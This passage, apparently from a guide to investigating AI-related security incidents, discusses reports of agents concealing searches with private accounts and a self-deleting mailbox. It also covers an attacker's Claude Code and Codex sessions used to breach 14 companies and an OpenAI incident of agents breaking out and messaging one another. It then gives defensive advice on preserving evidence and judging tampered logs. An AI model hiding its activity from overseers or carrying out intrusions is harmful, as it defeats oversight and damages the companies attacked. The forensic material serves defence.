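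The Straits Times reported that the agents had opened private accounts that concealed their searches, and a temporary mailbox set to delete itself after 48 hours. Its headline said they had "covered up tracks", but Asymmetric could not determine whether this was deliberate. An agent may choose a disposable mailbox to confirm a new account by email because it is free and quick to open, and the mailbox is then deleted automatically. An administrator had deleted one message in the team's evidence from its original site, but another website had kept a copy.

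### Agent sessions recovered by OALABS

In a case from June 2026, the attacker left the decisive record in a working directory on a compromised server. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the server's owner noticed that someone was using it to attack others, downloaded the directory before cleaning the server, and gave it to the researchers.

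Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes a directory of over 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The logs included the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning, and they documented break-ins at no fewer than 14 companies. Cisco's research team, Talos, has collected many such prompt logs from machines that run coding agents. An investigator can therefore sometimes recover prompts even if the model's provider has deleted its copy.

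Nothing in the logs confirmed that the attacker made any money. This is weak evidence that he made none, because he could have sold the data or collected an extortion payment without using the agents. The agents' estimates of the stolen data's value are not evidence of a sale.

The attacker had copied his Claude installation from a software developer. If he also used the developer's login, Anthropic's records would have pointed to the developer. The session logs pointed to someone else, because the attacker had asked Claude to edit a résumé with a full name on it and had revealed his home network address. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, though the résumé could have been another person's.

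### Handling evidence after suspected tampering

The server owner in the OALABS case preserved the evidence first, which was the most important step. Cleaning a compromised machine protects its users but can destroy the only record of the attack, so investigators should copy the evidence to a system outside the intruder's reach before anyone repairs the machine. They should start with whatever will disappear soonest: the contents of memory, then short-lived outside records, then logs close to the end of their retention period.

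Copying takes time, during which an intruder can do more damage or delete more entries. Disconnecting the machine from the network while leaving it switched on is often a reasonable compromise, since it cuts off the intruder and keeps the memory intact. However, it doesn't stop a program the intruder left behind from erasing files. The investigators should also compute a digest of each copy as soon as it is made and give the digest to someone outside the team. If a suspect later turns out to have worked on the investigation, the digest will show whether anyone has changed the copy since the digest was computed.

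Investigators next need to find the last checkpoint from before the break-in. They often move the date of the break-in back as they learn more. OpenAI's response began with an alert on 19 July, but its investigation traced the relevant break-out to 8 July, an earlier compromise to 26 June, and the first messages between agents to May.

Suppose the example company finds that an intruder's first strange login was at 02:10 on 14 March, so it trusts the log up to the 02:09 checkpoint. A week later, it learns that the intruder had stolen the administrator's key at 02:10 on 9 March. The trusted part of the log now ends five days earlier, and about 21.6 million more entries are in doubt.

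Entries after the last trusted checkpoint may well be true, but each one needs support from a record the intruder could not write. For example, the gateway's list could confirm that a request arrived at 03:00 on 12 March, but not that version 7 answered it. Entries that incriminate someone need the same support as harmless ones, because an intruder can plant a colleague's name. Investigators can conclude very little from the absence of an entry in this part of the log.

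When investigators find no evidence of misuse, their report should state which records they searched and how complete those records are, because readers can't otherwise tell how thorough the search was. For example, it could state that the gateway's list, which normally holds 99.9% of requests, shows no call from the stolen account between 9 and 20 March, and that nobody kept a record of requests typed directly on the model server.

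Investigators can also estimate how many altered entries their searches missed. Suppose two searches find 40 and 30 altered entries, with 24 in common. The second search found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If its 30 finds are also 60% of all altered entries, there are about 50 in total. The two searches found 46 of them, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Two searches by the same AI model would probably miss the same subtle changes, which would make the estimate too low.

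Each report needs a date and a list of the records still missing. Hugging Face said in its first notice that it was still assessing the effect on customers, so readers had reason to wait for the fuller account it published eleven days later.
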